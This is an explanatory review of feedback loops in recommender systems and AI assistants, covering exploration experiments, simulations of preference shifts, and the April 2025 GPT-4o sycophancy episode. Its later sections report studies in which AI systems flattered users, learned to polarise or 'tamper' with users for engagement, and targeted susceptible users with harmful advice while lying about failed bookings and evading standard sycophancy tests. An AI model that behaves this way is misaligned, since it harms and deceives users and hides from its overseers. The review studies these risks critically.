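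Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) extend this idea to repeated retraining in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. They assume that past data influence new recommendations only through the preferences that the last model inferred. The company has that model, so it can calculate how likely each recommendation was. Their method, CAFL, uses these probabilities to estimate how people would respond if the system's earlier guesses had not determined what they saw. A rule against recommending the same item twice reduces some probabilities to zero, but CAFL can handle this by using responses from other rounds. In simulations, it improved predictions more than earlier corrections did, and it could reduce homogenisation.

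Krauth and colleagues borrow responses from other rounds by assuming that a person's response to an item stays the same over time. The basic method would miss a change in taste, though they suggest an extension to handle it. Accurate estimates also don't guarantee a varied feed. If baking really is Ana's favourite, a system that always shows the corrected model's top-scoring item will still show her baking.

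Xu and colleagues compared several corrections on film ratings and Amazon electronics reviews, using three recommendation models and two time intervals for each. They treated a smaller change in the variety of recommendations as a sign of a weaker echo chamber. Propensity weighting reduced the change in seven of the 12 comparisons, by up to 16%, and increased it in the other five, by up to 8%. Their own method adds imagined histories in which a user rejected a recommendation or chose something very different. It reduced the change in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.1% and 25%. No user saw these recommendations, so the tests can't show how people's responses would have affected the next round of data.

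### Live experiments with exploration

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. The platform is unnamed but is presumably YouTube, since the researchers work at Google.

An ordinary experiment would miss much of exploration's benefit, because both groups share a catalogue and the control group can also see any good video that exploration uncovers in the treatment group. The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users, for example by giving 5% of users access to one 5% of the videos and another 5% of users access to a different 5%. In the treatment group, the system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had enough positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it received afterwards.

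In the first week, exploration more than doubled the number of videos with over 100 such responses. Over three months, it raised the number of videos with more than 10,000 responses by 48%, more than 1 million by 51%, and more than 10 million by 54%. The gap in weekly successes widened because creators in the treatment group produced more videos that found an audience.

To test whether a larger pool of successful videos makes users more satisfied, the team hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The more videos it hid, the more the number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The team estimated this number with a model that predicts survey answers. The result is only indirect evidence that exploration helps, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites. The team also acknowledges that the benefit of a larger pool may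 level off.

*PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a fairer comparison at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. One group lost fresh content, while the other lost the same amount of content chosen at random. In this long-term test, the retention benefits of exploration outweighed its short-term drawbacks.

The Google team also tested exploration directly. For six weeks, they used a form of Thompson sampling, one of the learning methods Jiang and colleagues simulated, to rank videos by the chance that a viewer would finish them. Viewers responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose.

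These results don't rule out what happened in those simulations, where a little random noise sped up degeneration. If exploration leads Ana to chess, her satisfaction may rise whether chess joins her other interests or eventually replaces them. The small increase in topics does suggest that interests broadened on average, at least for six weeks.

### Does reranking keep working?

Reranking changes the order of the list before anyone sees it, without changing the model's scores. Most studies test it once, on a fixed log. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) tests two reranking methods over about 50 simulated rounds of recommending and retraining. xQuAD promotes less popular items, while calibration matches the popularity of recommendations to the popularity of items in each person's history.

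On a dense set of film ratings, calibration and xQuAD kept popularity bias lower throughout the simulation only at high settings (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On Epinions, a product-review dataset with far fewer ratings relative to its size, the effect could be quite limited. xQuAD often did more than calibration to get less popular items recommended, possibly because calibration copies the user's history, and the loop keeps adding popular items to that history.

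The simulation probably overstates how well both methods work. Its users pick at random from a list of 30 and usually give the item a good rating, so an obscure film added by reranking is as likely to be picked as the best match. Real users might ignore it, and the next model would learn that they weren't interested. Holzleitner and colleagues also applied the reranking in every round, so they tested whether it keeps working while in use, but not whether its effects last after it stops.

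### Letting users correct the feed

Direct controls let users tell a recommender what they want instead of waiting for their clicks to change the model's estimates. In October 2026, Facebook began rolling out a page called "Your algorithm", where users can add and manage topics for their feed and short videos. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), they can also say in their own words what they want more or less of, and recommendations change within the same session. Meta gives no measurements of how much the feed changes or how long the change lasts.

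The system combines users' explicit requests with what it has inferred from their behaviour. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when the two later conflict. His example is someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results, and who keeps seeing articles about it after the friend is found to be well. He argues that an explicit pause on a topic should last for its stated period, even if the person reads a related article during that time.

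If a feed has two stable states, it matters how long the system applies a request to see less of a topic. Under the invented rule, baking's share settles at 84% if it starts above 50% and at 16% if it starts below. After a one-time request that cuts the share from 84% to 60%, the share returns to 84%, but after a cut to 40% it falls to 16%. A request that the system applies in every round could keep baking's share low even if the first cut were small.

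A reset clears the old profile, but Instagram then starts personalising again from later interactions. Trattner points out that controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

### Does braking pay?

Operators have a commercial reason to use some of these measures. Exploration helped Google and Pinterest keep users, and demoting borderline videos raised interactions on Facebook. But more variety can reduce engagement. Su and colleagues at Google report that exploration often appears neutral or harmful for engagement in ordinary tests. In the Spotify podcast experiment, switching from personalised suggestions back to the popular list to broaden people's listening would have reduced streams by about 22%.

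The benefits of exploration may also come too late to influence the decision about whether to keep it. Suppose exploration lowers engagement by 0.5% immediately, then raises it by 0.05 points a week. A four-week test would show a 0.3% loss, although engagement would recover fully after ten weeks and be 0.8% higher after half a year. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), based on discussions with people from several platforms, reports that companies care about long-term results but usually extrapolate them from short experiments. At least seven platforms run some experiments for three months or more.

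Even a perfect long-term test would favour only those interventions that slow the loop and also keep users coming back. If baking videos slowly crowd out Ana's other interests and she opens the app more often as a result, a retention metric will count the change as a success. Companies sometimes act for other reasons, as YouTube may have done when it demoted borderline videos in 2019. But the experiments at Google, Pinterest and Facebook give companies no commercial reason to prevent a preference shift that users enjoy.

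## Does a more capable recommender make the loop stronger?

The answer depends on which capability improves. A recommender can become more capable by predicting people's choices more accurately, running on a larger or newer kind of model, or planning for engagement over weeks instead of predicting the next click. In simulations, more accurate recommenders strengthened some effects of the loop but not others, and larger models kept somewhat more variety. Planning has the clearest potential to make the loop stronger, because a system that plans can get more engagement by changing its users. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, and none of the studies measured feedback strength directly.

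### Accuracy and segregation in four cities

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated where people eat in the Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco metropolitan areas. They took residents' daily schedules from six months of GPS records and let a recommender influence only the choice of venue on each food outing. The recommender offered up to 20 reachable venues that were not yet full, and the simulated residents always picked one. It retrained weekly on the last four months of visits, for about three simulated years.

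To measure segregation, the researchers divided residents into four income groups, based on the typical income of their home neighbourhoods. They then calculated what share of each person's company at food venues came from each group. If p is a group's share, the person's segregation score is

S = ⅔ × Σ |p − ¼|

The score is 0 for someone who meets all four groups equally and 1 for someone who meets only one group. Someone who meets the four groups 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time scores ⅔ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.27.

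The accuracy score also runs from 0 to 1. It tests each algorithm on real visits that residents made in the two months after the training period. A prediction scores 1 if the venue the person went to is first on the list, 0.5 if it is third and 0 if it is not in the top 20.

In Boston, residents' real visits gave an average segregation score of 0.291. The simulated results were:

| Algorithm | Ranks venues by | Accuracy | Segregation | Effect of retraining on segregation | Venues unvisited, trained once | Venues unvisited, retrained weekly |
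|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | the person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | +0.046 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| ItemKNN | similarity to venues the person has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| UserKNN | visits by similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | −0.025 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Markov | where everybody tends to go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | −0.027 | 12.0% | 47.1% |

In all four areas, the more accurate algorithms left people more segregated. UR-POI left them 15–21% more segregated than their real visits did, and retraining caused about three quarters of that difference. Under UserKNN and Markov, retraining made people less segregated, so whether the loop increased segregation depended on the algorithm.

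Retraining also caused 55–75% of the venue loss in every area and under every algorithm. The loss built up gradually. In Boston, the share of unvisited venues was still growing after three years of weekly retraining, but it levelled off within weeks if the algorithm was trained only once.

Part of the reason is that a venue with no visits in the last four months drops out of the training data. Suppose Ana eats out 20 times in four months and goes to a certain noodle bar once. If she then chose among her old places in proportion to her past visits, she would have a 0.95^20 = 36% chance of missing the noodle bar for the next 20 outings. After that, UR-POI would never suggest it to her again. (A venue counts as unvisited if no simulated resident went there for three months. A real restaurant would have other customers.)

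A recommender's accuracy did not predict how many venues lost their visitors. ItemKNN left the fewest venues unvisited in every area and UserKNN left the most, probably because UserKNN recommends the same places to similar people.

In this study, a more accurate algorithm is not a more sophisticated one. UR-POI only counts a person's past visits, and it scores well because people tend to return to familiar places. Weng and colleagues also tested LightGCN, a neural network, in Boston. Its accuracy was only 0.180, but it left people less segregated than their real visits did, at 0.224, and left only 17.8% of venues unvisited. The study is good evidence that a company that picks its recommender by accuracy on old data could pick the most segregating one, but weak evidence that a more advanced model would make people more segregated.

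A fairer test would keep the same algorithm and vary only its accuracy. The study comes closest to this with a reranking method that gives little-visited venues a bonus. With the bonus set to reduce accuracy by at most 15%, venue loss in Boston fell by 54–75%, and segregation fell by 4–14% under every algorithm except Markov. But the bonus is designed to promote neglected venues, so the improvement doesn't mean that errors in general would help.

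### Accurate predictions and tastes that never form

Samsun Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes an economic model in which a recommender's errors can help. People in the model enjoy a style of music more as they hear more of it, until they have heard too much and tire of it.

Suppose Ana plays 50% of the rock songs that an app suggests and 30% of the jazz. If she heard ten jazz songs, she would start to like the style and play 80% of the jazz suggested after that, but the app stops suggesting jazz after three songs. Its estimates of 50% and 30% are correct for Ana's behavior so far, and without suggesting more jazz it will never collect data that contradicts them. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium.

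The model includes two kinds of recommender that get stuck. The first treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality and ignores the effect of its own past suggestions. The second accurately accounts for familiarity but optimises engagement over too short a period, while tastes take years to develop. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that the first kind eventually stops exploring.

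Boredom can slow the loop in other models, but it does not solve the problem here. The recommender may alternate between a good item that people have heard too often and a poor one, never withholding the good item long enough to learn that people would enjoy it again.

Knight's simulations added random errors to the recommender's predictions. Moderate errors improved listeners' long-run enjoyment, because the system recommended unfamiliar music more often and favourites less often. Large errors made listeners worse off.

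Listeners in Knight's model get bored, unlike the users in Jiang and colleagues' model, but they can still end up with a narrow selection. The worry about accuracy therefore doesn't depend on people always wanting more of the same. However, the harm in Knight's model comes from combining accurate prediction with short-sighted or mistaken decisions. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could add variety deliberately without making its predictions worse. Knight's model uses no data from real listeners, so it can't show how common the problem is.

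### Larger and newer models

A generative recommender gives each item a short code and recommends an item by generating its code one element at a time, much as a language model generates words. A sourdough video might have the code "food, baking, bread", although the real elements are numbers that may not match any category people would recognise. Older recommenders usually score each item separately.

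*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation called RecLoop. About 5,000 simulated shoppers chose office products, and about 20,000 chose toys and games. A language model played each shopper, using a profile based on a real person's Amazon history. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper picked one of five recommended products, and the recommender then retrained on the new choices.

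The range of categories each shopper saw generally shrank more slowly under the generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, than under the older ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec. The other measures were less consistent. In the table, overlap is the average Jaccard index between two shoppers' recommendations after 15 rounds, and the Gini coefficients are for exposure across all toys and games.

| Recommender | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini for toys, round 1 | Gini for toys, round 15 |
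|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (older) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (older) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

For office products, shoppers' recommendations overlapped less under both generative recommenders than under the two older ones. For toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four. The generative recommenders also concentrated exposure on fewer toys from the start. Their Gini coefficients rose less than those of the older recommenders, but they had much less room to rise and still ended higher.

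The codes themselves also became less varied. For office products, the ten most common opening elements covered 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last, while the later elements stayed more varied. In the sourdough example, TIGER would increasingly recommend items from "food" but still recommend different foods.

Yang and colleagues also compared versions of OneRec with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. After 15 rounds of recommending toys, the largest version still used 233 of the 256 possible code elements in the last position, while the smallest used 70. The largest version had the most varied codes throughout, so some of this difference may have existed before the loop had much effect. Size helped less for office products. The researchers ran each setting only once and did not check the simulated shoppers' behaviour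 against real shoppers' choices. The results are some evidence that larger models can preserve variety, but not enough to expect it of large recommenders in general.

Another simulation found that adding language models to a recommender can favour popular items. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three ways of using a language model on data about films, books and local businesses. In one system, the model generated artificial user choices to add to the training data; in another, it wrote profiles of users and items; and in the third, it recommended items directly. Simulated users then consumed the recommendations, and the systems were retrained over five periods.

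On all three datasets, the systems with invented choices and written profiles recommended items more popular than the ones people had actually consumed. The direct recommender kept popularity about level or slightly reduced it. Park and colleagues suggest this may be partly because 4–13% of its recommendations were items that didn't exist. Across the systems, the bias towards popular items generally grew over the five periods.

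The profiles show how a language model can add its own errors to the loop. On the film data, the model guessed the wrong occupation for 93% of users and labelled many of them film critics, an occupation that did not appear in the data. Newer models made similar kinds of error.

However, Park and colleagues measured popularity against people's real choices rather than against the same recommender without a language model. Kowald found a similar bias in ordinary algorithms, so the language model may not have caused the whole gap. Park and colleagues' main test also assumed that people consumed only what the system recommended. When half of the new data came from real choices, the biases were generally weaker.

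The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues found that generative recommenders often preserved variety between categories and between users, but exposure still became more concentrated under all four recommenders. Park and colleagues mainly measured popularity effects, which the newer models in RecLoop didn't prevent either.

A little evidence also comes from real users. Spotify reported in August 2026 that GLIDE, a generative podcast recommender, increased listening outside people's habits by up to 5.4% and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%, in tests that involved millions of users, according to Salvador. Spotify produced the figures itself and built GLIDE partly to encourage discovery. The tests therefore show that a newer model can broaden listening when a company wants it to, but not what the model would do with a different goal or after many rounds of retraining.

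### When changing the user pays

A recommender trained to predict the next click isn't rewarded for a recommendation's effect on later clicks. A reinforcement learning system learns which actions bring the most reward over time, so it can be rewarded for showing a video today that leads to clicks next week. A discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next click matters, and at γ = 1 a click tomorrow counts as much as a click today.

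Suppose an app recommends one video to Ana today and one tomorrow. She clicks on 60% of baking videos and 50% of angry political videos. Seeing a political video today would raise her chance of clicking on one tomorrow to 90%, but wouldn't change her interest in baking.

Two baking videos would bring 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 expected clicks. Two political videos would bring 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and one of each would bring 1.1 in either order. A next-click recommender shows baking on both days. A system that plans shows politics on both days if

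0.5 + 0.9γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ

which is true when γ is greater than ⅓. Nobody has to instruct the system to change Ana. It only has to learn that this sequence brings more clicks.

The next-click recommender can still change her. If it showed her a political video by chance, her click rate would rise to 90% and it would show her more of them. But its training does not reward it for giving up a click today to produce that change.

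The jump from 50% to 90% is far larger than any effect on real users that researchers have measured, but small effects can also increase total clicks if they add up. Suppose each political video raises Ana's click rate for the next one by only one percentage point. Political videos would do worse than baking for the first ten showings and match baking's total expected clicks after 21. After 30, they would have brought in 1.35 more expected clicks than baking. This assumes each showing has the same effect.

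### Early tests of the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead a system to exploit its influence on its own data. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting zero for both would normally be best, but if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. If both numbers start with a variance of 1, predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number reduces the average in later steps to about 1.25.

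The program did not learn this strategy under ordinary training. The researchers then trained several copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. This selection could favour copies that had made their own future task easier, and the programs often learned to do so. In a simulated news recommender, the same method made users' interests change earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built changing interests into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase the change.

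A company could create similar selection without reinforcement learning. If it tests several next-click recommenders for three months and keeps the one with the best retention, it may choose one that changes users in ways that keep them coming back. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each copy between separate environments, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

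Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that plans. They use "user tampering" to mean changing people's opinions or preferences as part of a strategy for long-term engagement. In their simulation of political content, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, which let it get more reliable engagement later from content that matched their new views.

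Hiding people's opinions from the system would not prevent this, because it can learn from clicks alone. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob recognises his friends in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but the next political article will affect their later clicks differently. The students' opinions therefore influence the system's rewards, even though the system never observes those opinions.

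Kasirzadeh and Evans also describe Carroll and colleagues (2022), who examined how reinforcement-learning recommenders can shift opinions and proposed changing what the system optimises. Farquhar and colleagues instead tried to limit a system's ability to find opportunities for manipulation. These papers make the incentive plausible, but a simulation that assumes recommendations can change people cannot show how easily they change real people. The reward for changing them may also be tiny, as the Effective Altruism Forum post on Russell's claim argued.

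Some platforms use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, and Kasirzadeh and Evans name Facebook as one that has begun to. This alone doesn't show how strong the incentive is, because a system with γ close to 0 would behave much like a next-click recommender. Outsiders would also need to know what the company rewards, how far ahead it counts rewards and how it chooses between versions of the system. The 2026 simulations of restaurants, shopping and language models don't measure the incentive either, since they did not test recommenders that plan. Yang and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of OneRec's training to keep the comparison with older models fair.

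Planning could also be good for users. Knight recommends longer evaluation periods and recommenders that account for their own effect on familiarity, so that people have time to acquire new tastes. Such a system might keep suggesting jazz to Ana until she enjoyed it, but it could also use the same abilities to make her angry about politics. In both cases she responds weakly a few times and then strongly many times, so a reward based only on engagement can't distinguish them. Longer planning is likely to increase a recommender's influence on tastes, but whether Ana benefits depends on what the company rewards.

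### Has any study found a threshold?

None of these studies found a level of capability at which the loop suddenly changed, though most could easily have missed one. Weng and colleagues compared four different algorithms rather than one algorithm at many levels of accuracy, and Yang and colleagues tested only three model sizes. In Knight's model, long-run enjoyment rises and then falls as prediction errors increase, with no sudden change. Dolan mentions a threshold in that model, but it is how much of something unfamiliar a listener must hear to appreciate it.

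In the two-step example, the best plan for Ana switches from baking to politics when γ passes a threshold of ⅓. The threshold is ½ for someone whose click rate would rise to 80% instead of 90%. For someone whose rate would rise to only 70%, politics never beats baking over two days. Because thresholds differ between people, the average feed could change gradually as γ increased. Researchers could test this by training the same recommender on the same simulated users at many values of γ and counting how many users' tastes changed at each value.

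## Does the record carry over to AI assistants and more capable systems?

The record carries over only in part. AI assistants such as ChatGPT write answers instead of choosing items from a catalogue, but companies can train them on users' reactions, so the risk of a system learning to win approval in harmful ways carries over. The slow pace of past changes and the chance to reverse them carry over less reliably, because both depended partly on how companies built and ran recommenders. Direct evidence about assistants is thin, consisting mainly of one episode that a company described in detail, experiments with simulated users, and a study of chat logs that can't establish causes.

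### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

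OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

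For example, suppose Ben asks an assistant for its opinion on a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, so training favours flattery even though the ratings themselves haven't changed.

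OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

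Most of this episode was a single training change, not a feedback loop. In a full loop, people would rate the flattering answers and the next model would learn from those ratings, but OpenAI does not describe this happening. Parts of a loop were in place, however. The ratings came from people already using ChatGPT, and users' approval in the trial helped OpenAI decide what to release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If users' approval influences every release decision, the company will tend to select models that please people in short trials, even if it never trains directly on their ratings.

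OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the days after the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help if people eventually tire of flattery. It may not help if flattery changes what they want, because a system that plans for long-term approval could then win more approval by changing their preferences.

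Rolling back the update did not undo its effects on people who had already talked to the model. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, points to a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The commentary argues that this had been happening for some time but that the update made it much worse. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem was before or after the update.

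### Harm that only a few users see

The flattering tone was easy to notice because OpenAI had given it to every user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user approval can also produce harm that most users never encounter.

"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes experiments that repeatedly retrained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that could reward harmful answers. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage self-destructive behaviour, claim that failed bookings had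 succeeded, and agree with extreme political views. The behaviour became more extreme as training continued.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the emotional-support conversations susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged harmful behaviour when talking to them, but behaved appropriately with the vast majority.

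An average can hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the model gives harmful answers to 90% of them and to nobody else. Only 1.8% of all conversations are harmful, and a random sample of 50 has a 40% chance of containing none. Standard tests can do worse than a random sample if their questions lack the details that trigger the behaviour. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

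Two attempted remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores without reducing the harmful behaviour much. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the model being trained switched from lying about failed bookings to talking people out of travelling.

Averages can also hide large differences in real assistants. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic about its assistant, Claude. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in only 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The figures don't show whether a feedback loop caused the sycophancy or whether the shares were rising.

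Williams and colleagues tested how user feedback changes the model. They didn't test how the model changes users, since their simulated users started each conversation afresh and couldn't become more dependent on it from one round to the next. The study is good evidence that training on approval can lead a model to harm selected users if their ratings reward the harm, but it can't show how many real people would give such ratings. The researchers argue that even a tiny share could matter, since the effect showed little sign of fading as they made the susceptible group smaller.

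The result also differs from Russell's claim that a system will change people to make them more predictable. In the emotional-support conversations, the model found the people who already rewarded harmful answers, so it didn't have to change anybody.

### Do people's chats become more alike?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what could happen when users do learn from an assistant. The assistant picks up beliefs from people and repeats them. People take this repetition as independent confirmation, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the assistant. Qiu and colleagues call the result lock-in if some beliefs become dominant and alternatives fade.

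In their mathematical model, an assistant and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy observations of it, and users don't talk to each other. The assistant gives each user's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the assistant's belief a weight of λ₂. The feedback strength for one trip from the users to the assistant and back is

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If this is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the true value. If it is greater than 1, the estimates settle on a false value, even though users keep observing. New observations add evidence at a steady rate, but the double-counted evidence grows exponentially, so early errors outweigh everything that comes later.

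With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to pass the threshold for lock-in. If the assistant instead has a million users and gives each a weight of one millionth, together they count as much as one person. The feedback strength is then λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the assistant's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues recognise that people give each voice less weight in a larger group. The threshold holds within their model, but they don't estimate which side of it any actual assistant is on.

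They also used a language model to simulate 100 people, who each held a view on a controversial topic and consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's views. Over 200 rounds, opinions gathered near one end of the scale on all four topics tested. This shows that the loop can occur in ordinary language, but the researchers assigned each simulated person a level of trust in the authority, and nobody received new evidence.

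The team's real data came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models on a third-party website over a year. They picked out the concepts people mentioned that related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied those concepts were. If the loop reduces variety, the trend in variety should bend downwards whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

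The trend did bend downwards after all three version changes in the data. The rest of the evidence is mixed:

- Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.
- Other measures of variety gave no clear result for the last GPT-3.5 update.
- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures moved downwards after updates once the researchers had adjusted for time and other factors, but only two of the changes were statistically significant.

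Even a clear bend would not prove that a loop caused it. If a new version answered political questions more briefly or refused more of them, people might raise fewer political topics even if the model had learned nothing from its users. Qiu and colleagues write that "we aren't yet certain why there are such drops" and describe their evidence as preliminary. A company could test this better by training two versions that differ only in whether they learn from recent conversations and randomly assigning users to them.

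If the bends are real, they also fit the pattern from older platforms, where most of the sudden changes that researchers could explain began with something the company did.

### What people conclude from the recommender record

The record can support a reassuring view, because changes across whole platforms were mostly gradual, companies had the data to measure them, and users' boredom and new items slowed the feedback loops. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, although they don't base their argument on recommenders. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly, because organisations and habits take time to change. They also argue that benefits and risks appear when people deploy a system, which gives users, companies and governments many chances to intervene.

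Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI's effects to be predictable. They say social media had unforeseen effects on society, and that harm from sycophantic chatbots surprised most observers. They therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to respond quickly to harms nobody predicted. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, quotes their emphasis on continuity between AI's past and future effects. Anyone reassured by the record of recommender systems has to assume some continuity of this kind.

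The record can also support concern. The internal warnings about Facebook's 2018 ranking change took three years to reach the public. Engagement was good for business, so companies had a reason to correct problems slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that slow change can become irreversible. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work bit by bit, the dependence weakens, and anyone who refuses to use AI loses to competitors who do. There might never be a single moment when people clearly had to stop.

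Kulveit and colleagues say little about recommenders. They write, without giving data, that recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive. They also write that society became aware of the dangers of social media algorithms "slowly and painfully". They call this kind of awareness a cultural antibody, and worry that faster change will leave too little time to develop it. Experience with recommenders supports their point about late recognition, but it gives much less support to the idea of irreversible loss, because researchers have rarely tested whether a platform's effects reverse.

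A third view is that past observations are weak evidence either way, because a system can behave well below a threshold and badly above it. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people reach the truth at a feedback strength of 0.9 and a false belief at 1.1. The strength would rise from 0.9 to 1.1 if the users and the assistant each trusted the other only about 11% more. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a traffic simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues in which navigation apps could increase travel times and emissions once enough drivers used them. A shortcut that saves time for 50 cars can jam with 500, and a study of the first 50 drivers would not reveal the problem.

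This view is a good reason not to treat a quiet past as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that a threshold lies ahead. Wu and colleagues predict a critical level of reliance on AI but have not tested that prediction. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) makes a similar prediction about AI models' own traits, not about recommenders: as models become more competent, they will become harder to steer, and the change will come quickly. The paper does at least specify that its prediction would be wrong if researchers measured a model's behaviour at many stages of training and found only smooth change.

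Which view is most useful depends on how a new system differs from a recommender, especially in the speed of its feedback loop, its ability to plan, the breadth of its influence, and whether its operators can still undo what it does.

### Speed of the loop

At a feedback strength of 1.02, a deviation takes 35 rounds to double. That is almost three years if each round lasts a month, or five weeks if each lasts a day. The threshold is the same in both cases, but people have far less time to notice the deviation when rounds are daily.

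Some safeguards act in every round, so they keep pace when the loop speeds up. A system that gives 20% of its places to exploration, for example, does so however short the rounds are. But journalists, regulators and outside researchers may need months to investigate a problem, so a faster loop completes more rounds before they finish.

Speed isn't a clear difference between recommenders and today's assistants. Pedreschi and colleagues list speed among the features that distinguish AI recommenders from older influences, because companies can retrain them with little or no human oversight. Five major updates a year is slow compared with the weekly retraining in some of the simulations. An assistant's memory can create a faster loop for one person without any retraining. For example, if Ana describes a theory about her colleagues, the assistant may present it back to her as established fact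 the next day. OpenAI reports that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also doesn't cover changes to tools people already use, which a company can make within days. They note that hardly anyone used "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year after their release. Then GPT-5 began switching between models automatically, and use rose dramatically. OpenAI took two days to roll out the flattering version of GPT-4o, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

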